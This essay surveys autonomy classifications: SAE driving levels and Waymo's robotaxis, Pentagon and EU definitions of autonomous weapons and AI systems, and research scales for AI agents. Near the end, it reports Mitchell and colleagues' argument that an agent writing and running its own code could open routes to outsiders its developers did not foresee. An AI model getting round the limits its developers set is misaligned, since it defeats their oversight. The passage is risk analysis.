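Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and its passengers have no driving duties. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a robotaxi passenger who dozed off on the way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. He was free to sleep because a level 4 car does not rely on its passenger to take over. In a level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat must stay awake to take over when the system requests it.

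Waymo's cars are level 4, not level 5, because they work only in certain places. By August 2026 they were in 15 US cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept encountering situations they had no script for.

In November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several incidents. In one, a Waymo tried to drive past a police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then stopped using interstate highways nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update to deal with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. These changes shrank the cars' operational design domain, but Waymo stayed at level 4 because the level does not measure the domain's size. SAE therefore holds that an accurate description of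 a feature needs both its level and its domain.

Remote staff make it harder to assign a car a level. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, cites a 2024 New York Times investigation which found that Waymo, Zoox and Cruise all employed technicians to help their cars remotely. Cruise had 1.5 workers per taxi, and they stepped in every few kilometres. Guillaud takes this as a reminder that self-driving cars do not really drive themselves.

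Under J3016, the level of a car with remote staff depends on what the staff do. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, and the car still does the driving. For example, a car might stop for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a worker looking through its cameras might tell it that the object is an empty bag. A car can get this kind of help and still be level 4. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance, which SAE does not count as automation. A car that relies on a remote person to take over when it fails, even occasionally, is level 3.

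Waymo's rating therefore holds as long as its staff only advise the cars and the cars can always reach a safe stop by themselves. Guillaud still has a point about autonomy, because a car that needs a worker's opinion about a bag is less autonomous than one that does not, even though both can be level 4. SAE would call a system that depends on outside help for important functions "cooperative" rather than autonomous.

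### Ratings by ability instead of design

Under J3016, the maker assigns a driving feature's level. The level expresses what the maker designed the feature to do and what the maker tells users to do. J3016 rules out rating a car by watching how well it drives, because SAE says no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level.

This has some odd consequences. A level 4 car in development is still level 4 when a safety driver supervises it during road tests. A level 5 car that gets stuck on one road is still level 5. A person who falls asleep at level 3 is still the fallback-ready user in SAE's terms, although nobody is ready.

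The rule makes sense because people need to know their duties before they set off, and they cannot work them out from a car's recent performance. A level 2 system that drives perfectly for a month may still fail to detect a lorry the next day, because its maker built it assuming somebody would be watching.

A car's SAE level states what its maker intends the system to do and is not a test result, so it is weak evidence of what the car can do. A cautious company could assign level 2 to a system that rarely needs its driver, and an overconfident one could assign level 4 to a system that often fails.

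### Coming back at short notice

At Level 3, people may stop watching the road, but they must resume driving when the car issues a request. J3016 requires the car to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In that time, a person who was watching a film has to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel, which is difficult. Takeover experiments can test how well people do this.

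UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, made this arrangement binding in the countries that apply it. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The speed limit was first 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h, the speed for which Mercedes is designing its next system. The car must check that the driver is in the seat and available. If the driver does not respond to a request, the car ordinarily waits at least ten seconds and then begins to stop.

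J3016 has no such requirement at level 3. Some level 3 features can stop themselves in some circumstances, but the definition relies on the person. Critics of level 3 have used the ten-level list from 1978 to show why this matters. They compared several ways in which a car could hand over control:

- **Switching off regardless.** The car asks the driver to take over within a set time and switches off when the time is up, whether or not the driver has responded.
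- **Waiting for the driver.** The car makes the same request but switches off only after the driver has taken over. Otherwise it tries to stop safely. This corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level list, where the machine needs a person's agreement before it acts.
- **Allowing a refusal.** The driver can decline, and the car then tries to stop safely. If the driver does nothing, the car switches off. This corresponds to level 6, where the machine acts unless someone vetoes it.

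Let *p* be the chance that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit when that happens, *b* the benefit of the car stopping itself, and *c* the harm from a moving car that nobody is driving. If the driving system switches off whether or not the driver has taken over, the expected value is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If it waits for the driver and stops the car when the driver doesn't respond, the expected value is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is higher whenever the driver might not respond.

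To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that drivers respond to nine in ten requests to take over, and that a successful handover scores 1 point, a safe stop 0.5 and a car with nobody driving −100. A car that switches off regardless averages −9.1 points per request, while one that waits for the driver, and stops safely if there is no response, averages 0.95. A car that lets the driver refuse falls in between, because refusing helps drivers who know they cannot cope but not those who fail to notice the request.

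The critics concluded that a level was missing between 3 and 4. They suggested either restoring a level from the 2014 edition of J3016, in which the car asks for help but can stop safely if none comes, or rewriting level 3 so that the car acts when the driver does not.

Their calculation assumes that drivers respond equally often under each design. People who know that the car will stop by itself might make less effort to stay ready. That would reduce the advantage of the safer design, but the effect would have to be large to outweigh the danger of a car with nobody in control. The argument is a good reason to require a backup at level 3, as the UN regulation does, but a weaker reason to add another level. Under SAE's existing rule, a car is level 4 if it can always reach a safe stop without help and level 3 if it sometimes needs the person.

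### Hands, eyes and driver

The public also confuses levels 2 and 3. Auto Innovators (2022), an American car industry group, wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers about how level 2 differs from the levels above it, especially in what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* reports surveys that compared SAE's levels with a set of categories designed for consumers. With both, people were best at telling the extremes apart. The paper proposes reducing the message to two words, "driving" and "riding". Level 3 fits neither word well, since the person is not driving but may have to start driving.

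Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, has proposed a different replacement. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said that SAE's scheme "is good for engineers" but that customers needed simpler language (Mobileye, 2023). *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2023) sorts systems by whether the person must keep their eyes on the road, whether they must keep their hands on the wheel, and whether there is a driver at all.

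| Mobileye's category | What the person does | Nearest SAE levels |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on, hands on | Drives, while the system watches for mistakes | 1 and 2 |
| Eyes on, hands off | Supervises the system | 2, often marketed as "2+" |
| Eyes off, hands off | Does something else, but stays in the driver's seat | 3 and 4 |
| No driver | Rides, while a remote worker helps if the car gets stuck | 4, as in a robotaxi |

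Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's main change is to merge levels 3 and 4 for private cars. They argued that any car that lets people look away from the road should be able to pull over and stop on the shoulder by itself. They thought it unsafe to let a level 3 car stop in its lane. They would keep a qualified driver in the seat, but only for situations in which the car has already stopped, such as a deadlock or a police officer directing traffic.

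They also objected to level 3 systems with low speed limits. If a system works only up to 40 mph, the driver has to take over whenever traffic goes faster than that. The American version of Drive Pilot, which was limited to 37 mph, had this problem.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in the scheme. It coined the term "Level 2+" and sells an eyes-on, hands-off system. The scheme gives that system its own category, while J3016 puts it in level 2 with simpler products. The argument about stopping on the shoulder doesn't depend on that interest, and it is close to what the other critics of level 3 wanted.

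SAE and Mobileye disagree about how many categories there should be and whether levels 3 and 4 belong together, but both put a boundary at the point where a person may stop watching the road. This agreement makes it less likely that the boundary is just a by-product of SAE's numbering.

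## Drawing a legal line across a graded scale

SAE leaves legal liability to the law, and legal rules usually require a yes-or-no answer. A military official has to know whether a weapon needs special approval, and a company has to know whether the law on AI covers its software. The US Department of Defense and the European Union have each written a yes-or-no test for autonomy, even though autonomy varies by degree.

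### A person in, on or out of the loop

Military writers often sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. A person is in the loop if the weapon attacks only what that person has chosen. A person is on the loop if the weapon chooses and attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the weapon chooses and attacks by itself and nobody can stop it.

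The Pentagon's rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts. The revised edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three kinds of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
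- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that lets operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that the military intends to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, so the line falls between weapons that wait for a person's approval (a person "in the loop") and weapons that a person only supervises (a person "on the loop"). This is close to the change of default between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level list. The definitions barely changed in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the department had deleted "human" before "operator", but the new edition defines an operator as a person.

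A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So an officer who orders a weapon to destroy the tanks crossing a certain bridge has selected the targets, while an order to destroy any tank of a given model leaves the selection to the weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding, tracking and identifying targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering to the target. The targeting system that Harari described in Tokyo would therefore be semi-autonomous, if it counts as part of a weapon. The directive sets no minimum time for an officer's approval.

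The classification also depends on how people mean to use the weapon, so, as with SAE's levels, the hardware alone doesn't determine it. Some homing missiles switch on their sensors only after launch and then attack whatever they detect. The department still calls them semi-autonomous if crews fire them so that the chosen target is probably the only thing in view.

Autonomous weapons are allowed, but three senior officials must approve one before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces can use it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review, but both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

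### Three dimensions of autonomy

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the new edition in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), Scharre and Horowitz argued that people use "autonomy" for three different things, and that a machine can vary in each independently.

One dimension of autonomy is the person's role, which is what "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe. Another is the machine's complexity. People tend to call a toaster automatic and a programmable thermostat automated, and some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or that behave in ways nobody could predict from their code. Scharre and Horowitz found no clear boundaries between these categories. The third dimension is the kind of decision people hand over. A landmine and a toaster are both simple and work with nobody in the loop, but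 the mine can kill someone by mistake.

Under the directive, a weapon's classification depends only on a person's role in selecting the target, not on the weapon's complexity. A missile with far better image recognition would still be semi-autonomous as long as a person chose what it hit.

Harari's stricter test, which requires learning, concerns the machine's complexity, while his remark that an AI weapon can pick its own target concerns the person's role. A machine can therefore meet one of his descriptions but not the other, as several old weapons do.

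### Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles at short range. Patriot is a land-based battery that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds an enemy radar to attack.

| Weapon | In service | What people decide | What it selects by itself | Limits |
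|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, in automatic mode | From 1980 | When to switch it on, and the rules for what counts as a threat | Which incoming object to shoot, and when | Short range; crew aboard can switch it off |
| Patriot, in automatic mode | From the mid-1980s | Where to put it, when to switch it on, and the rules for threats | Which aircraft or missile to shoot, and when | Defends an area around the battery; crew can stop it |
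| Harpy | From about 1990 | Which area to search, and that the targets are radars | Which radar to dive into | Attacks only signals that fit its criteria; nobody supervises each attack |

Scharre and Horowitz list Patriot under 2002, but that date fits a later version.

Phalanx and Patriot are operator-supervised autonomous weapons when they run in automatic mode. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences. Militaries accept them because missiles may arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. But the same shortage of time weakens the supervision. Scharre and Horowitz admit that the crew may be too late to prevent a wrong shot and able to prevent only the next one. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person who cannot realistically override a machine is out of the loop in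 practice.

Harpy is autonomous without supervision, more because of its endurance than its intelligence. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM can fly 90 km at over 1,200 km/h, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A crew that fired it without a particular radar in mind would probably waste it. Harpy can fly 500 km at up to 185 km/h, which takes at least 2.7 hours, so it has time to search for a radar without needing a more sophisticated sensor than HARM's.

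The directive would treat these three weapons differently even though all three count as autonomous. It exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or overwhelming attacks and target equipment rather than people. Phalanx meets these conditions, and so does Patriot when it protects a base from missiles. An American weapon like Harpy would need senior review.

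These exemptions account for some of what the yes-or-no test leaves out. Scharre and Horowitz note that the danger also depends on whether a weapon can move, how large an area it covers, whether it attacks people and how much it can destroy. Jeffrey Caton, in a paper for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, wanted military policy to treat autonomy as variable rather than as a fixed property of a system. That would describe weapons better, but an official would still have to decide which ones to send for review. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* argued for categories on those grounds. Although the categories are matters of degree, it said, separating them lets planners and lawmakers treat the most threatening type differently.

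The drawback is that some weapons near the line are treated very differently because of a small difference in how they are used. A highly automated missile avoids senior review if an operator picks the target, even if that takes only a moment.

### What the old weapons do to the word "first"

If an agent is a machine that selects what to attack without a person choosing it, AI was not the first agent. An atom bomb cannot pick its target, as Harari says, but Phalanx could in 1980. In the same decade the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for ships by itself, which it withdrew in the 1990s.

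A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that people made the real decision in advance, since engineers wrote the criteria for a hostile radar and Harpy only found an object that met them. Scharre and Horowitz define autonomous weapons by what the human has decided, because they did not want to say that a weapon "decides" anything. But the reply turns the claim into one about learning, because the new thing about AI would then be that nobody wrote the criteria. A weapon that learned nothing could still kill people whom no operator had chosen.

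The date of the first autonomous weapon depends on the definition. In the Second World War, German submarines fired the Wren torpedo, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Some critics say that any homing weapon selects its own target, which would make autonomous weapons more than 70 years old by 2015. Scharre and Horowitz reject this view because the submarine's crew had already chosen the ship. It would still be hard to count the Wren, Phalanx and Harpy all as tools in Harari's sense, which requires that the user has full control.

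### The AI Act's "varying levels of autonomy"

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may also adapt once in use. It must have a stated or unstated objective and infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

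The Act does not list levels of autonomy, although its phrase "varying levels" suggests a scale. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to read the phrase. The Commission published a draft on 6 February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025), and formally adopted the text that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

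The Commission describes a range from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that need no human involvement, and it excludes only the fully manual ones. A system still qualifies when a person types in all of its data, as long as it produces an output that the person did not exactly specify. The Commission also refers to a "reasonable" degree of independence without saying how much that is.

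The definition therefore covers a range of autonomy levels, but a system either meets it or does not. A recruitment program that suggests a candidate to a manager and one that hires the candidate automatically have different levels of autonomy, but both can be AI systems. The level of autonomy still matters once a system meets the definition, because the Commission expects a provider to consider it when planning human oversight. Legal duties depend mainly on what people use the system for, and the Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any under the Act.

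This low threshold stops a company from escaping the law by adding a person who clicks "approve", but it also means the autonomy requirement excludes very little. A programmable thermostat would pass this part of the test because it runs the heating by itself.

The Act does not cover the thermostat because the thermostat does not infer. The Commission calls inference an indispensable condition, and the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. An email filter that learned to recognise spam from labelled examples is an AI system, even if its owner checks every message it removes. The Act does not require a system to learn during use, so a system can qualify without meeting Harari's stricter test.

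The boundary of this condition is not clear-cut. The Commission includes early medical programs that reasoned from experts' knowledge, but excludes a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules. It also excludes linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, even though it accepts that such methods can infer. The Commission treats many years of established use as one sign that a system does only "basic data processing". The definition is therefore a risky basis for arguing that AI is new, because a method's age can count against calling it AI.

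The American and European tests also cover different machines, because the Pentagon's test depends on who selected the target, while the European one depends mainly on how the system arrives at its output. The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, but even if it did, a Harpy that followed fixed rules would probably fall outside its definition, which does cover the spam filter.

### Lines for rules and lines in machines

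A legal line can be useful and well placed even if nothing changes in the machines at that exact point. Similarly, many cars show an ice warning when the air outside falls to 3 or 4 °C. Engineers could have chosen another temperature for the warning, and water would still freeze at 0 °C.

The authorities can move such a line without changing any machine. A new definition could reclassify Phalanx as semi-autonomous, for example, and it would still fire as before. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hasty revision would weaken the safeguards. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, preferred a modest update.

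Scharre and Horowitz openly fitted their definition to a purpose. Before defining autonomous weapons, they assumed that such weapons mostly did not exist yet, so a definition that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. This is sensible if the aim is to regulate future weapons without banning old ones, but it means that the definition cannot be evidence that autonomous weapons are new. The definition still covered the supervised defences of some 30 countries, which they had to treat as an exception.

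Their line reflects a real difference, since HARM is of little use unless its crew knows of a target, while Harpy is useful without a known target. But flight times could fall anywhere between four and a half minutes and 2.7 hours. Engineers could build a missile that searched for 20 minutes, and officials would then have to ask how its crew meant to use it. Similarly, the driver's duty changes between SAE's levels 2 and 3, but the technology improves gradually.

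Whether a line set by convention can ever support a difference in kind is a separate question. A line based on differences between the machines themselves would remain if the Pentagon and the EU repealed their rules.

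## Grading an AI system by ability and autonomy

AI researchers have published several lists of the levels that the EU's AI Act leaves undefined, all since 2023, but they disagree about what to grade. One scale compares a system's performance with people's, another is based on what the user still has to do, and another on whether the programmer or the AI model decides the next step. The same system can therefore be at the top of one scale and much lower on another.

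### Performance and generality

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes replacing that single threshold with a series of levels. The paper examines nine existing definitions and grades what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether it is conscious. An ability counts if the system has demonstrated it, even if the system has not been deployed.

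"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems in a grid by performance and generality. Performance has six levels. Generality has two categories, narrow for systems that do a limited set of tasks and general for systems that do a wide range, including learning new skills.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
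| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

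Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and a later revision renamed it.

To rate a system, an evaluator compares it with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were at level 2 for short essays and simple coding but at level 1 for most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them level 1 overall.

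Morris and colleagues did not supply a test, so the placements in their grid are estimates. They left open which tasks should count and what share a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. Ruling out a level is easier than confirming it, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A system's ability may also be hard to use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people found it hard to write good instructions for it.

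AlphaGo's rating supports part of Harari's remark that AI far exceeds people in agency and creativity in games such as Go, since AlphaGo outperformed nearly everyone. But the grid has no column for who starts the system or who approves its actions, so a high level is no evidence of agency.

### Tool and agent on the same scale

Morris and colleagues graded autonomy separately, by the role that the AI plays.

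| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task, and AI does minor parts of it | Checking grammar |
| 2: Consultant | AI does a substantial part, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training at chess against a program |
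| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Making scientific discoveries with AI |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that works by itself, not yet possible in 2023 |

Harari treats tools and agents as two kinds of thing, but on this scale they are levels 1 and 5, with three roles in between. Better performance "unlocks" the higher roles, but people still choose the role. For example, the best chess programs are superhuman, but a player who trains with one uses it as a collaborator. Morris and colleagues add that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, a driving instructor will have reasons to use a car with no automation.

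The scale shows that "tool" and "agent" can name points on a range, but not that the range is unbroken. It is also poorly suited to comparing AI with older machines, because its lowest level requires both that there is no AI and that a person does everything. A thermostat has no AI but does some of the work itself, so it doesn't fit anywhere on the scale.

The name of the top level, "agent", is also unusual. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, point out that computer scientists historically used the word in a different sense, and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. In July 2024, OpenAI shared with its staff a list of five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Agents are third on that list, two stages below an AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

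### One request at five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's role instead of the machine's. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user's involvement. The user can be a person or another AI that has asked for the agent's services.

They argued that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and they illustrated this with an imaginary agent that stays the same throughout. It can operate a computer's screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Developers could build it to handle this request in five ways:

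- At level 1, the user is an **operator**. The user plans the research and carries it out, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code.
- At level 2, the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.
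- At level 3, the user is a **consultant**. The agent does most of the planning and the work but asks for advice, such as which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
- At level 4, the user is an **approver**. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments. It interrupts the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs permission for something consequential.
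- At level 5, the user is an **observer**. The agent finds the data, analyses them and writes the report. The user can read a log of what it does and can switch it off in an emergency, but cannot otherwise influence it.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user at both, but it asks different things. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent picks a format, such as a casual document with bullet points, and asks the user to confirm it. On the ten-level list from 1978, that choice of format would be at level 5, because the computer acts on its own suggestion once the person approves.

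The example is a thought experiment, but it shows that capability alone does not determine how autonomous an agent is, because the agent has the same model and software tools in all five versions. A limited agent can also be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues describe one that can use only a calculator but processes figures in the background all day without supervision.

An agent's capability still limits how much autonomy developers can give it. They can make a capable agent ask permission for everything, but they cannot make a weak one write a good report unaided. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and their argument is strongest as a claim about how much freedom developers have within that limit.

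If one AI system can be a level 1 assistant in the morning and a level 5 researcher in the afternoon, the statement that AI is an agent describes how somebody has set the system up, not the technology as such. A defender of Harari could answer that having this choice is new, because nobody could have set a printing press to level 5. But pilots could already switch an autopilot on and off, so this answer distinguishes AI from the autopilot less well than from the printing press.

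Other researchers have begun to use the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for ranking the risks of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts them and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Most tests of AI agents measure how often the agent completes a task alone. Feng and colleagues proposed an "assisted evaluation", which looks for the smallest amount of help that lets the agent succeed. It works as follows:

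1. The evaluator picks a set of tasks and a threshold, *T*, for the success rate.
2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a helper, who may be a person or another AI. The helper gives only the help typical of level 4, such as approving or rejecting an action, and keeps a record of it.
4. If the agent still falls short, the helper adds the kind of advice typical of level 3, and becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches *T*.
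5. The evaluator uses the record of the successful round to decide the level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes 55% of its tasks alone, 70% with approvals, and 85% with both approvals and advice. It is level 3 if the threshold *T* is 80%, level 5 if *T* is 50%, and at most level 2 if *T* is 90%. A level from this test therefore means little without the threshold and the tasks.

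The procedure also takes a lot of testing, because it needs five rounds to find that an agent is level 1. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and then adding or removing help.

They want such a test because pass-or-fail results can mislead. Some AI companies' safety policies set thresholds based on whether a model can complete certain tasks, such as earning money, by itself. If one agent earns money unaided and another fails only because it needs a single approval, the second looks safer by this measure, but anyone willing to click "approve" would get much the same result from it.

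The test is less successful at isolating the developers' choice. An agent designed to wait for permission will fail the first round however capable it is, and so will an agent that never asks for anything but is bad at the work. Both may receive the same level, and the success rates would not distinguish them, though the helper's record might. SAE avoided this difficulty by having the maker declare a car's level instead of inferring it from performance.

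Feng and colleagues proposed "autonomy certificates", which would give the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent and evidence of how it behaves to an outside body, which would test the agent before issuing a certificate. A new tool or working environment would require a renewal, because either could change when the agent involves its user.

### Four dimensions instead of one

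Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, gave agents separate ratings on four dimensions. They took autonomy from the SAE levels for cars and added goal complexity, generality and efficacy. They divided generality into degrees, whereas Morris and colleagues had only narrow and general systems. The table paraphrases three of their scales.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
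|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the person in charge dictates | Has no goal | Can do no task |
| 1 | Does one task, with direct oversight of the rest | Pursues one goal directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a longer series of actions | Masters a family of related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Works in several different fields |
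| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Works in most fields of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Can also set its own goals and interpret vague ones | Can do every human cognitive task |

Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings. It depends on how much the agent can change and whether its environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment is a closed world, such as a game. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, as when it gives advice. In a physical environment, it moves or alters real objects itself.

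| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the top row, every step down or to the right adds one level. A minor effect on physical objects therefore counts the same as complete control of a simulation. That equivalence is debatable, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the levels rough guides whose weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

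They then combined the four ratings into an "agentic profile" for each of four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a chatbot only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with software tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 could answer questions in many fields, but it needed a person to start each task and could affect the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also control a browser and carry out long series of actions, so it scored higher on everything except generality. The Waymo car acts directly on the physical world and balances safety, speed and comfort, but it can only drive. AlphaGo had one goal, winning at Go, and its actions could affect only the game.

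These profiles only partly rank the systems. On every dimension, Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car scores at least as high as AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. For example, the Waymo car has more autonomy than Claude but less generality, so which is more of an agent depends on how much weight each dimension is given.

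AlphaGo's autonomy rating depends heavily on how its task is defined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave it a 3 because people had to start and end its games, fix technical problems and make sure it followed tournament rules. Within a game, however, AlphaGo chose every move without supervision, so a 3 seems too low if the task is playing Go.

The same tables can rate a thermostat, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not do so. It would score 1 for both goal complexity and generality. Its efficacy would be 3, the same as Claude's, because it has a minor effect on a physical environment. Its autonomy could be 1 if the task is looking after a house, or 4 if the task is keeping a room warm. By these scores, the AI system differs from the thermostat most clearly in the complexity and variety of the goals it can pursue, and much less clearly in its ability to act without a person.

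A profile describes one version of a system in one use. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, giving a model tools can greatly increase its efficacy, better reasoning can raise both its autonomy and its goal complexity, and memory lets it pursue goals for longer. Releasing it to hundreds of millions of users also raises its efficacy, even though the model itself does not change. They therefore recommend re-rating an agent regularly, and ask when a modified agent becomes a different one.

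### Who decides the next step

A program's code can also reveal how much control an AI model has. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, graded agents by whether the programmer or the model determines what the program does next. Their scale has five steps, applied here to the program that books a train to Leeds:

| Step | What the model controls | The train-booking program |
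|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | It prints the model's advice about trains |
| Router | Which of the programmer's paths to follow | The model chooses between the timetable page and the fares page |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | The model picks the search function and enters "Leeds, Friday" |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | The model searches, compares and fills in forms until it has finished |
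| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model finds no function for one railway's website, so it writes one |

An engineer can often determine the step from the code before anyone uses the program, which is cheaper and safer than a trial. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact. Their imaginary research agent can run code, and if it writes that code itself, it is at the top of this scale, even though the user of its level 2 version can take over at any time.

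Mitchell and colleagues used their scale to argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They considered how moving up the scale affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. More autonomy often brought benefits, such as more help for the user, but also increased many risks. Their best argument is about security. On the first four steps, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code may open a route to outsiders that its developers did not foresee.

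They also cited a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people found the error by checking other warning systems. They concluded that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, while agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and harm.

The evidence for this is a review of research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often agents at each step cause harm, so their analysis explains why risk might rise but not by how much. They also used two definitions of full autonomy. Their scale requires only that the model writes and runs new code, but they argue against systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes code inside a sealed-off computer meets only the first definition, and their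 argument against it is much weaker.

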